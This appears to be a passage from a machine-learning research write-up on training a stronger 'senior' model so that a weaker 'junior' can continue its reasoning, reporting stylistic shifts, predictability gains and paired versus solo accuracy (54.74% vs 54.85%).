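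The senior learned to write text that the junior could continue. After ordinary GRPO, the model used more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules than the junior did. The tandem senior used more phrases that connect steps, such as "this gives". Its text was also about 9% easier for the junior to predict, on the usual measure. Nearly all of that improvement came at steps that make sense only with the earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". Being able to predict a step should make it easier for the junior to continue, though predicting a step is not the same as understanding it.

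Staying close to the junior doesn't fully explain the result. The strong penalty made the senior's text slightly more predictable to the junior than tandem training did, but it lowered solo accuracy by more than five points. In tandem training, the senior could still change its reasoning wherever that helped the pair finish the problem.

Even after this training, working with the junior did not raise the senior's score. The pair solved 54.74% of problems and the senior alone solved 54.85%, so the training only removed the loss in score from sharing the work. That is useful when a weaker agent or a person has to take part. The main results use the same junior for training and testing, so the senior may have learned to work with this particular junior more than with weaker models in general.
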